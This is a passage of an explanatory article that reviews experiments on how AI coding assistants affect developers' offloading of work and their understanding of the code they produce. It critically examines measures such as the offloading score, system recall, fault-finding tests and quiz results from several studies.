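The one-hour group had a significantly higher offloading score, and its average score was higher for each of the four applications. The time limit had almost no correlation with the number of AI interactions (−0.01) and a weak correlation with the fraction of time spent using AI (0.17).

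Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often, in 25.6% of their labelled interactions compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They handed over execution more often (38.5% against 29.6%) and rejected output less often (15.6% against 22.8%). One developer with four hours repeatedly asked an assistant how to redesign the timer's buttons and history, read its suggestions, and in one case kept editing by hand without using them.

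Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than the existing measures, but the comparison put the existing measures at a disadvantage. For the self-report, developers answered a question about how mentally demanding the task was. A deadline can make a task more demanding while help from AI makes it less so, and these effects may cancel out. Developers also reported in the survey how much of the thinking they had done themselves, which is much closer to reliance, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' answers.

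The share of code is low for developers who use AI regularly because the researchers counted only lines they could confidently trace to a tool. Even so, the share was almost three times as high in the one-hour group. A p-value of 0.018 for one measure and 0.072 for another is not evidence that the first is better, which the researchers could show only by testing the difference between the two measures directly.

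Two of the reported figures for code share also conflict. The paper reports a correlation of 0.17 with the time limit and a p-value of 0.072. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.17 would give a p-value of about 0.3, and a p-value of 0.072 would require a correlation of about 0.29. If the p-value is right, code share's correlation was closer to the offloading score's 0.37 than the paper suggests. The paper also reports a 43% increase in the offloading score, but the averages imply 46%. Padmakumar and colleagues list the paper as unpublished on their project page, so a later version may correct these figures.

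The developers' own impressions partly support the score. Those with higher scores tended to feel less ownership of the finished project (a correlation of −0.37). They also tended to say that the AI had done more of the thinking, but that correlation was only 0.23, which could easily arise by chance among 40 people. Trust in the AI's output was almost unrelated to the score (−0.07), but 35 of the 40 developers rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the question did little to distinguish between them.

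### What the counterfactual adds

The share of AI-assisted steps separated the two groups nearly as well as the offloading score did. The share's p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 with the time limit. Padmakumar and colleagues report the share among their general statistics but leave it out of the comparison with other measures. Calculating it doesn't require estimating what anyone would have done without AI, so comparing it with the offloading score is a natural way to test whether that estimate is worth making.

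The two measures are closely related. Let s be the share of a person's steps that are AI-assisted, and let k be the average number of estimated steps that replace each one. The number of steps saved is then s × n × (k − 1). Dividing this by m gives:

Offloading score = s(k − 1) ÷ (1 + s(k − 1))

For Daniel, s is 0.3 and k is 6, which gives 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6 as before. If k were the same for everybody, the offloading score would rank people in the same order as the plain share of AI-assisted steps. The counterfactual can change that order only if some people's AI-assisted steps replace more work than others'.

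In the experiment, k seems to have been similar in both groups. If it had been exactly 6 for everyone, the group averages for s would give scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the 0.451 and 0.308 the researchers found. This calculation is rough because it treats each group's averages as one person's values, but it suggests that most of the difference between the groups' scores came from the share of steps and very little from the estimated alternatives.

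The counterfactual may still help compare individuals. One developer's prompt might produce a whole page, while another's might correct a comma. Both count as one AI-assisted step, but only the first replaces much work. The experiment did not test whether the score handles such differences well.

Both measures also depend on how much work a person does alone. If Daniel finishes his page and then takes 15 more steps to adjust its colours by hand, his offloading score falls from 0.6 to 15 ÷ 40, or 0.38, although the assistant did the same work as before. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Developers with one hour averaged 17 AI-assisted steps and 132 steps alone, while those with four hours averaged 18 AI-assisted steps and 157 alone.

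These averages call for caution because the difference in total steps was not statistically significant. Dividing the average number of AI steps by the average total gives AI shares of about 11% and 10%, much closer than the 16.4% and 9.7% found by averaging each person's share. Much of the wider gap must therefore come from people in the one-hour group who took few steps in total and used AI for many of them. The developers with more time did not, on average, use AI in fewer steps, so the groups' scores may differ partly because those developers did extra testing and polishing. The labels are better evidence that the groups also used AI differently.

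### Whether the estimated steps are realistic

Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to judge five of the estimated alternatives to steps in their own work. The developers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each alternative was a reasonable way to reach the same goal. More than 60% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 15% were 1 or 2. The researchers say that over 85% of the alternatives were plausible, but this includes those rated 3, the midpoint. A developer could also agree that nine listed steps were reasonable while knowing that she would have needed only four.

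The researchers also generated alternatives for four short programming tasks and compared them with recordings of people doing those tasks. The alternatives resembled recordings of the same task more than recordings of other tasks. This shows that the language model wrote about the right subject, but not that it got the number of steps right, which the score depends on.

Other research suggests that language models overestimate the work that AI saves. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long the work in its own staff's sessions with a coding agent would have taken without AI. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates made by staff, and most were too long. One explanation METR offers is that people specialise and do their usual tasks faster than a typical engineer would. The errors in these time estimates may not carry over to estimates of the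 number of steps, but both methods use a model to estimate the work people would have done without AI.

An example on Padmakumar and colleagues' project page shows how a score can be too high. A developer asked an AI how to add a button that fetches recipes, and read its plan. In the counterfactual workflow, the model replaced this one step with seven, including writing the search function, connecting the button and testing it in a browser. But the developer then implemented the plan and tested the feature without further AI help. Those later steps remain in the counterfactual workflow, so it includes some of the work twice.

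The page shows five steps from this session, which alone would give a score of (11 − 5) ÷ 11, or 0.55. If the AI's plan had replaced only two of the seven estimated steps, reading documentation and deciding where to put the code, the score would be (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0.17. In the page's other example, the estimated steps also include browser tests that the developer then ran anyway.

A developer who discards the AI's answer and writes the code herself can also receive a higher offloading score for steps she still had to do. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the estimated alternatives to rejected output were about as long as those for output that developers reused directly, and that alternatives were longest when developers questioned or debugged the output. METR, by contrast, instructed its model to count rejected work as zero minutes. Giving credit for rejected output probably didn't create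 the difference between the two groups, because the developers with four hours rejected output more often, which would have raised their scores more.

People do some things only because AI makes them easy, which also complicates measurement. According to a METR estimate, one staff member would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 out of eight pieces of coding work without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues gave all their participants a list of required features, which limits this problem. In ordinary work, Daniel might have left out the reminders if he had needed to write them himself. The four steps he saved there would then be steps he never intended to take, and his score without the reminders would be 0.55.

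The calculation also compares everyone with the same imaginary average developer, whether they have 20 years of experience or could not have built the page at all. Padmakumar and colleagues used one average developer for everyone because estimates for each person based on a short recording would be unreliable. The score is therefore better understood as an estimate of how much work the person handed over than of how much effort they saved.

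Steps are an imperfect measure of mental effort. A developer might think about a design for ten minutes without touching the keyboard, and the recording would show nothing. In the recipe example, saving a file and restarting the server count as one step, the same as writing the function that searches for recipes. Saving and restarting take almost no thought, and she would learn much more about how the program works from writing the function.

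To test how far the scores depended on technical choices, the researchers changed the model's reasoning effort, switched to a smaller model from the same company, and reworded a fifth of the steps. The distribution of scores hardly changed, although this doesn't show that each person's score stayed the same. The researchers did not report repeating the earlier stage that turns a recording into steps, and that stage can also affect the scores. If the software split each of Daniel's seven solo steps in two and changed nothing else, his score would fall from 0.6 to 0.47.

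The paper's other test replaced some AI-assisted steps with the estimated steps for doing the same work alone, and the score fell. The test could hardly have failed, because the replacement makes n larger and leaves m the same. Replacing a random 20% of the AI-assisted steps should remove about 20% of the saved steps and so lower the score by about 20%. The reported fall was 12.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

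Models from different companies may disagree more than the stability test suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute, asked three of them to estimate how many hours engineers would have needed to make changes to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. The models largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If another model's step estimates for Daniel's three AI-assisted steps were lower by the same factor, his score would be about 0.30 instead of 0.60. Scores are therefore safest to compare when they come from the same model and recording software.

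## Measuring whether people understand the code they produced

Daniel's offloading score would be the same whether or not he understood the program he ended up with. To measure his understanding, a researcher has to question him about the program or give him a task that depends on knowing how it works. Researchers have run tests like these for decades, but almost always on code that someone else wrote. Oertel and colleagues looked through the 95 experiments in the review *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) and found none that measured how well people understood their own code. Researchers mostly assumed that people learned how a program worked by writing it.

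### Kinds of comprehension test

People can understand a program to different degrees, and researchers decide how much understanding to test for when they choose a task. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) states that "the task defines what 'comprehension' means."

The table gives an example of each main kind of test for the clinic's appointments page.

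| Kind of test | Example | Later need it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling design choices | Where does your program keep its list of reminders already sent? | Knowing where to start a repair, or telling a colleague how the program works |
| Predicting behaviour | The calendar sends the date 03/04/2026. Which day will the page show? | Checking that the program does what the clinic needs |
| Finding faults | One line of this function is wrong. Which one? | Debugging, and reviewing changes that an AI has made |
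| Explaining concepts | Why can one appointment fall on different days in two time zones? | Judging whether a design is sound, in this program or another |
| Extending the program without AI | Add a button that cancels an appointment and its reminder. | Maintaining the program when AI is unavailable or can't solve the problem |

*Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reports that the most common way to measure code comprehension is to ask people for information about a program. Researchers may ask them to describe briefly what the code does or to suggest a good name for an unnamed function.

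Questions also vary in the depth of understanding they require. *Considerations and Pitfalls* arranges them in levels, from reading a program's words and symbols to explaining in abstract terms what the whole program does. It treats knowing how to use code without knowing how it works as a special case. Daniel needed only this kind of understanding until the calendar changed its date format.

A person may also know what code is supposed to do without knowing what it actually does. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) discusses an experiment in which Wagner and Wyrich tested these two kinds of knowledge separately. Daniel could say that his page is supposed to show every appointment on the right day, but he couldn't predict what it would do with the date 03/04/2026.

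Questions about concepts, such as those in Shen and Tamkin's quiz on the Python library Trio, test knowledge that carries over to other programs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of learning from understanding, meaning the ability to reason about and work with one's own code. For example, Daniel could know a lot about time zones without knowing how his page handles them.

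Balepur and colleagues tested understanding in 54 computer science students, each of whom had built a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web with one of two AI tools. A language model helped write 12 questions about each student's code. Half tested recall by asking students to pick out the functions and page elements that existed in their program, or to say which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. The other half tested reasoning by asking what a snippet was for, or how the game would behave after a particular change to the code. Students then had 20 minutes to extend the game with another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button.

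When a language model writes a question, the wording can give away the answer, for instance by making the false options look odd. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording probably did not give away the answers.

The choice of questions can affect the conclusion. A student asked which of two equivalent snippets she used may fully understand both but not remember. Balepur and colleagues found that users of one tool scored worse than users of the other on three of four kinds of question, but not on questions about what would happen if the code changed. A researcher who had asked only about changes might have concluded that the tools were equally good for understanding.

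The questions seem to have measured understanding that is useful for maintenance. Students who scored higher on them extended their games more accurately, even after the researchers accounted for how complete the first version was. But the students made these changes soon after building the game, which is much easier than returning to a program after months away.

### How system recall works

Padmakumar and colleagues use the term "system recall" for their measure of understanding. After submitting their programs, the 40 developers in the time-pressure experiment each answered ten questions in their own words about how they had implemented the required features. For example, developers who had built the project planner had to explain what happened when someone deleted a task that had subtasks. The program might also delete the subtasks, block the deletion, or let the user choose.

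Software grades each answer against the developer's own code. It splits the code into snippets and retrieves a few whose text or file names share words with the question and answer. It then passes the snippets, the question and the answer to a language model, which assigns one of four grades.

| Grade | Score | When the model should give it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0 | The main point is wrong, or the snippets don't support it |
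| Partially correct | 0.33 | The snippets support some important parts, but others are wrong, missing or unsupported |
| Mostly correct | 0.67 | The main point is right, with small omissions or overstatements |
| Fully correct | 1 | The snippets support the whole answer, and nothing important is missing |

The model is instructed to use only the snippets as evidence, give no credit for merely plausible claims, and choose the lower grade when in doubt. The developer's system recall is the average of the ten scores.

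If Daniel gives two fully correct answers, three partially correct ones and five incorrect ones, his score is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.33) ÷ 10, or about 0.30. If he gives ten vague answers that are all partially correct, he scores 0.33, the pass mark that Padmakumar and colleagues set. But he may be better prepared to repair the program in the first case, since he properly understands at least two parts of it.

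Interviews suggest that low scores can reflect real gaps in understanding. Padmakumar and colleagues interviewed two developers who had high offloading scores and poor system recall. The developers said they had answered wrong sometimes because they didn't know a feature was in their program, and sometimes because they had asked the AI for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what it produced.

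### How system recall can go wrong

Because the software looks for matching words, it can fail to retrieve the code that would prove an answer right. Suppose Ruth writes that her page "remembers who has already had a message". If the relevant function is *notifiedPatients*, in a file called *queue*, the software may retrieve other snippets. The model has to judge her answer from those snippets, so it should mark her wrong.

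Each answer lost in this way can lower the score by 0.1. Three lost answers would lower a score from 0.6 to 0.3, turning a comfortable pass into a fail. The right snippet is also harder to find in a longer program. If people who rely heavily on AI produce longer programs, retrieval errors will lower their scores more often, and it will look as though reliance has harmed their understanding.

Scores can also overstate how well developers understand their code, because several of the sample questions include likely answers. For instance, developers who built the break timer had to say whether it stored past sessions as "simple counters, timestamped entries, or structured objects". Someone who knew nothing about the program could guess correctly about a third of the time.

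It isn't clear how accurately the model grades system recall. Padmakumar and colleagues report no comparison between its grades and a person's, and they name the grader as gpt-5.2 in the main text but as the smaller gpt-5-mini in the appendix. When they tried both models on labelling the steps of developers' work, gpt-5-mini matched human labels less often, by 17 percentage points for one set of labels and 6 for the other.

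Such a comparison would not be difficult. Two programmers could grade a sample of answers while looking at the whole program, which would expose both retrieval failures and poor grading. Balepur and colleagues did a similar check on the model that scored their students' games. Two of the researchers scored 20 games by hand, and the model's scores agreed almost perfectly with those of the one researcher used for the comparison (Cohen's kappa of 0.96).

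Even with perfect grading, someone may remember a design choice without being able to repair the code behind it. If Daniel had read the assistant's closing summary, he might have written that "reminders go out through a queue" and received full marks. When patients started getting their reminders twice, he still would not have known how to find out why the queue was sending duplicates. Conversely, an experienced developer may forget where her program stores its reminders but find the place in half a minute by searching the code.

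### Searching for inserted faults

Oertel and colleagues tested a skill closer to repair by deliberately breaking working programs and measuring how well people found the faults. This gave everyone the same task, however much their programs differed, and made the answers easy to judge.

Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants learned whether they could use the assistant only after they had read the task and said they were ready to begin, so expecting help couldn't make them read less carefully.

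The researchers told participants that the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so that they would not study their code unusually closely. Once a solution had passed hidden tests, an experimenter inserted four faults, such as a number that was off by one, a reversed condition, or a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants then searched for the faults without outside help. They also searched for five faults in an unfamiliar solution to the third task.

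| Average result | Self-written code | AI-generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per fault found (95% confidence interval) | 32.5 (27.0 to 39.3) | 41.6 (34.4 to 50.1) | 87.2 (72.2 to 105.2) |

People searched their own code about 20% faster than the code they had generated, and found about 11% more faults in their own code. The 11% is relative, and the absolute difference is 8.5 percentage points. Each program had four faults, so this is roughly one extra fault found for every three people.

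The size of the advantage is uncertain. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that finding a fault took 21.7% less time in self-written code (p = 0.043), with a confidence interval from about 1% to about 38% less. They tested time per fault, which combines speed and success, and do not report a separate test of whether the difference in the number of faults found could be due to chance.

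The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer, since people needed about half as long per fault in code they had generated. They had probably learned something about that code from prompting the assistant and fitting its output together. But they had also spent time solving the problem, whereas they had only read about the problem behind the unseen code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the code from the effect of knowing the problem.

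Using the assistant cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, and people spent only half a minute longer searching for faults. For programs this small, that seems worthwhile unless one of the faults they overlooked would have had serious consequences. Oertel and colleagues think the trade-off may differ in larger systems. They also tested only a chat assistant, and people may learn less from a coding agent that edits the files itself.

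An unplanned analysis suggests that the way participants used the assistant made a difference. They took longer to find each fault if more of their final code came from the assistant or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. When both were true, the delay was larger than the two would predict separately.

Tests that ask people to find faults still partly measure memory. Participants said that they had found 59.3% of the faults they caught in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. Multiplying these percentages by the shares of faults found gives a rough breakdown of all the faults. People caught about 52% from memory and 36% in other ways in self-written code, compared with about 27% and 53% in generated code. On these figures, the whole advantage of self-written code came from faults that people said they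 remembered. Oertel and colleagues reply that memory and comprehension both help a developer do later work, which is true, but a memory of particular lines may not last long.

### When a test is too easy

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had read with and without AI. Twenty students each read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, and could ask the chatbot Gemini for help with three of the programs. After each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions without Gemini but with the code still on the screen. The average score was 3.22 out of 4 after reading with AI and 3.23 after reading without it.

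This doesn't show that AI made no difference to understanding. Students got every question right on 50% of the programs they had read with AI and 58.3% of those they had read without it. Someone with full marks may have only just understood the program or may have been able to rewrite it, and the quiz's inability to distinguish the two is called a ceiling effect. If the clinic had asked Ruth and Daniel only the two easiest of its ten questions, both would have had full marks, although Ruth could answer eight of the ten and Daniel only two.

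The experiment was also small. If we treat the 60 quizzes in each condition as independent, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about ±0.37 points, though this is approximate because each student took several quizzes. Oertel and colleagues' gap of 8.5 percentage points would be 0.34 points on a four-point quiz, so White and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. They describe their result as a lack of evidence that AI helps, not as evidence that it doesn't.

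White and colleagues also measured mental effort by timing how quickly students pressed a button when a small motor buzzed against their arm or shoulder, which it did every few seconds. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the AI condition, and still 6.9% more slowly during the quiz, when they no longer had the AI.

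White and colleagues suggest that students who had used AI understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer the quiz. That would explain how the students could get equal scores despite understanding less. But the researchers acknowledge that extra effort can also mean that someone is more engaged and will remember more. Measuring effort can't distinguish between these explanations, though a harder quiz might have.

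An earlier experiment with a longer quiz, reported in *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), did detect a difference. The tool it tested places short explanations directly beside code as soon as an assistant generates it. The 32 participants, nearly all graduate students who could program, did one short image-editing task with this tool and another with a chatbot in the code editor. Both tools used GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Participants learned only after finishing both tasks that they would be tested, with 20 yes-or-no questions about an important line of code from each task. They answered more questions correctly with the anchored explanations than with the chatbot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

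The test was narrow and worded much like both tools' output. In the 12 sessions that Yan and colleagues checked, 83.3% of the correct answers exactly matched one of Ivie's explanations, and 88.9% matched something in the chatbot's much longer replies. The result is good evidence that people absorb a short explanation in the right place better than a long one elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they could find a fault in the code.

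### Feeling that one understands

Developers' own ratings of how well they understand their code are easy to influence, though many researchers use them and they take much less effort to collect than test results. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports an experiment with 256 people in which a subtle hint beforehand about the code's difficulty changed how understandable people said it was. The paper recommends more robust measures, such as the number of comprehension questions people answer correctly.

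People's ratings of their own understanding have some value. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5 before searching it for faults. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. Balepur and colleagues also found that how well students thought they understood correlated with their test results.

But people may not notice a difference in their own case. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 18 rated their self-written and generated code the same, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. In interviews after the search, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. By then the researchers had told them what the experiment was about, which may have encouraged them to agree.

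These ratings also have a ceiling of 5, which 24 people gave their self-written code and 17 gave their generated code. Some of those who reported no difference may have understood one piece of code better but been unable to rate it higher. Others may have understood both about equally well, because the program was only one short function.

Developers may also lose track of how well they understand their code because they stop checking once it works. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they had looked over the generated code only superficially. One recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." This participant knew that something was missing. A developer who takes passing tests as proof that she understands the program doesn't know this, so asking her to rate her understanding won't reveal the problem. If researchers also give her a comprehension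 test, they can at least see how far her rating is from her score.

### AI, open code and delay

Whether people may use AI during the test depends on what the researcher wants to know. If Daniel may use an assistant, the test measures what he can do with it, not his own code comprehension. That is a reasonable outcome to measure, because he will have an assistant when he next repairs his page and a test without one may seem artificial. However, good results may depend on the assistant being available. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which developers who let AI steer their work did well only with AI and struggled when they had to show understanding or apply it elsewhere.

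A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. The freelancers in Padmakumar and colleagues' study worked remotely, and the paper doesn't mention any safeguard against looking up answers in the code or asking an AI. Developers who relied on AI most might also be the most likely to use it to answer the questions, which would hide any harm to their understanding. Balepur and colleagues expected students to break a ban, so they gave everyone a restricted chatbot for the extension task. It had no access to the student's program and was instructed to help only with syntax, in snippets of at most five lines.

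Researchers must also decide whether people can see their code during the test. White and colleagues kept it on the screen but allowed no more than three minutes for the questions, so students had little time to read it from scratch. Balepur and colleagues hid it, apart from the snippets in the questions. Hiding the code makes a test depend more on memory. Showing it is more realistic, because people usually have the code open when they maintain it, but fast readers may then do well even if they learned little while producing the program.

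The timing of a test also matters. Daniel's trouble began three months after he finished, but participants in all of these experiments took their tests in the same session or in a survey after the task. Balepur and colleagues propose repeating comprehension quizzes every few projects to study longer-term effects.

Testing people later could shrink or widen the gap that Oertel and colleagues found. If people do better with self-written code because they remember particular lines, their advantage should fade as they forget those lines. If writing the code also gives them a lasting idea of how its parts fit together, they may keep their advantage after people who generated their code have forgotten most of what they knew. Researchers could find out by testing half the participants immediately and the other half three months later. Testing the same people twice would be less informative, because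 the first test would make them think about their code again.

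## What experiments show about AI use and code understanding

People who used AI scored lower on tests of understanding in some experiments and about as well as people without it in others. The clearest losses come from two experiments in which people wrote new code with randomly assigned tools. When people modified an existing program, AI helped them complete more of the work, and their test scores showed no clear change in how well they understood the program.

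### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin studied whether programmers still learn a new tool if they use AI while working with it. They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. Most were professional or freelance programmers. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing asynchronous programs, which can work on one task while waiting for another to finish.

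After a short warm-up exercise without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. They also told participants to expect a quiz, according to a summary of the trial by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

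The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on seven concepts from the library. Participants could not use AI. They had to find errors, work out what code did and explain ideas, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because people would have lost points for syntax errors that a web search could fix.

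The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010), and it hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how fast people had done the warm-up. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4%, so it may be slightly smaller than 17 percentage points.

This loss came with little saving in time. Participants with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The 35-minute limit may have reduced the measured difference, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

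The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, for instance by calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result, and the quiz tested the same concepts. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the analysis by question type, and they did not vary the number of errors people ran into.

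Some developers report a similar change in their ordinary work. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that when programming with AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. They also said they found and fixed bugs about as often as before. The survey collected respondents' impressions and did not test what they understood.

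### What went wrong in the pilots

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main trial, and the first two failed because people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, which had 39 participants, 35% of the no-AI group broke the rule, often by copying the instructions into a chatbot and pasting back the answer. The researchers gave a stricter warning to the 107 people in the second pilot, but about 25% still used AI against the rule. They then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

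When participants in the comparison group cheat by using AI, the experiment's results understate the harm from AI use. For example, if AI use lowers scores by 16 points and a quarter of the comparison group uses it with the same effect, the measured gap will be only 12 points.

Recordings from the third pilot showed that some of its 20 participants scrolled between quiz questions and worked out answers from code printed in other questions. The researchers therefore spread the quiz over several pages, so that no question gave away the answer to another on the same page. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two. With five, people using AI finished more tasks in the time allowed and so encountered more of the library before the quiz, which could have hidden a loss of understanding.

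In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, only 60% of those without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with it. Several people without AI lost time on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text. The group with AI was significantly faster but scored lower on the quiz (d = 1.7), a much larger gap than in the main trial. In the main trial, everyone received hints about Python syntax, and the time saving was no longer significant. The assistant's advantage in the pilot may have come mostly from help with problems the experiment was not meant to study, though such help would still save time in everyday work.

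### Six ways of using the same assistant

The group that had AI averaged 50%, but scores within it varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people into six patterns of AI use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance: began with a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
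| Iterative debugging: repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation then comprehension: had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the result | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid: asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the average quiz score was about 33% for the first three patterns and about 69% for the other three. So half of these AI users scored far lower than the people without AI, and the other half scored about the same.

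The most informative comparison is between delegation and generation-then-comprehension. The assistant wrote the code in both, and Shen and Tamkin describe them as nearly identical except for the questions that people asked afterwards. Measuring reliance by the share of AI-written code would have put all six people in the same category, yet the delegation group scored 39% on average and the generation-then-comprehension group scored 86%. Daniel worked like the delegation group when he built his appointments page, while Ruth worked more like the other group when she asked the assistant why it had put the date handling where it did.

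The 86% is the average of only two people. Since the maximum score is 100%, both must have scored at least about 72%, so neither did poorly. But they chose to ask questions rather than being assigned to, and they could easily have been stronger programmers to begin with. The comparison is a good reason to test whether follow-up questions protect understanding, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of the size of any effect.

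Retyping the assistant's code didn't seem to help people understand it. Nine people pasted the code into their files, and another nine typed it out by hand. Those who pasted finished faster, but the two groups' quiz scores were not notably different.

The number of prompts was also a poor guide to people's scores. Those who sent more prompts scored slightly lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.22) and could have arisen by chance. People also tended to score lower when a larger share of their prompts were requests to debug or check code, and this correlation was stronger (−0.41, p = 0.043). However, Shen and Tamkin looked at many such relationships, so a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

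### A coding agent and a restricted chatbot

People using a chatbot have to describe what they want and put the answer into their program. A coding agent removes much of that work. To test how this affects understanding, Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent or a chatbot, with 27 in each group. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

The agent edited the students' files directly and summarized what it had done, and students could accept or reject its changes. The chatbot group started with the same restricted chatbot that everyone later used to extend their games, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt its short snippets. The experiment therefore compares having AI write most of the code with writing most of it oneself. It doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

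Students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Unlike the participants in the Trio trial, they did not know they would take a test on their code afterwards.

The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. But they scored much lower on questions about their own code (d > 0.80, p < 0.002), even though the agent had shown them every change. With the agent, game quality also no longer reflected programming skill. Students who had done better on a background quiz built better games with the chatbot, but novices using the agent built games as good as those of experts using it. The experts still understood their games better.

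The researchers asked students only about parts of the game they had attempted, so chatbot users with unfinished games might have faced an easier test. After the researchers adjusted for how complete each game was, agent users still scored significantly lower than chatbot users.

In the last part of the experiment, students had to extend their games without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. Students who had used the agent usually began with a working game but might not know which function checked for a winner, while students who had used the chatbot were more likely to know where that function was but might have to repair it before adding anything. Comparing only the extended games would not have shown this difference in understanding.

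To support this explanation, the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally complete, and found that the chatbot users extended their games better. This evidence is weaker than the main result because selecting students by how complete their games were undoes the random assignment. Building a complete game with only the chatbot took skill, while almost anybody could do so with the agent, so this comparison matches stronger programmers in the chatbot group with a more mixed set in the agent group. The researchers adjusted for scores on the background quiz, but its 12 questions measure programming skill only roughly.

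### How students worked with the agent

Agent users handed over far more of the work than chatbot users but sent half as many prompts while building the game, an average of 5.8 each compared with 11.6. Nearly 80% of the agent users' prompts copied requirements from the task description. Students who sent at least one such prompt averaged 65% on the comprehension questions, while those who translated a requirement into programming terms, for example by saying which page element should show the message, averaged 74%.

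Six students asked the agent to explain the code and averaged 64%. The paper states that students who copied requirements understood least, but its figures show that these six did slightly worse. Their result seems to contradict the Trio trial, where people who asked for explanations did well. Asking for an explanation of a whole project may teach less than asking about a function one has just received. But the difference may mean nothing, because only two students in the Trio trial and six in this one asked for explanations, and many students used more than one kind of prompt.

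Students who reviewed the agent's changes carefully also understood the code better. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, while the six who let changes through by simply sending their next prompt averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had higher scores on the background quiz, so skill may account for part of the difference. Their average was still lower than that of students who had used the chatbot.

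Balepur and colleagues also found that agent users understood their games better when the JavaScript file, which contained most of the game's logic, had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. The same was true when the file had a lower "volume", a measure that combines a program's length with the number of different symbols in it. The researchers suggest that developers could train coding agents to write simpler code.

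This may be good advice, but the analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 students. Students who gave the agent precise instructions may have received shorter programs, and thinking about the instructions may also have helped them understand the code. In at least one case, the agent added features that the task did not require, which made the code longer and harder to follow.

The finding on comments needs particular care because the comprehension questions hid most of the code, so they did not measure how well students could use comments to find their way around it. Several students wrote that comments had helped them see where to add new features. Students with well-commented code might have scored higher on a test with the program open on the screen.

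The students who used the agent knew they understood less, but still preferred working with it. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." They were only building a small game and received course credit for taking part, so they had little reason to care about understanding its code. Developers who expect to maintain a program for years might use the same agent differently.

### Changing a program that already exists

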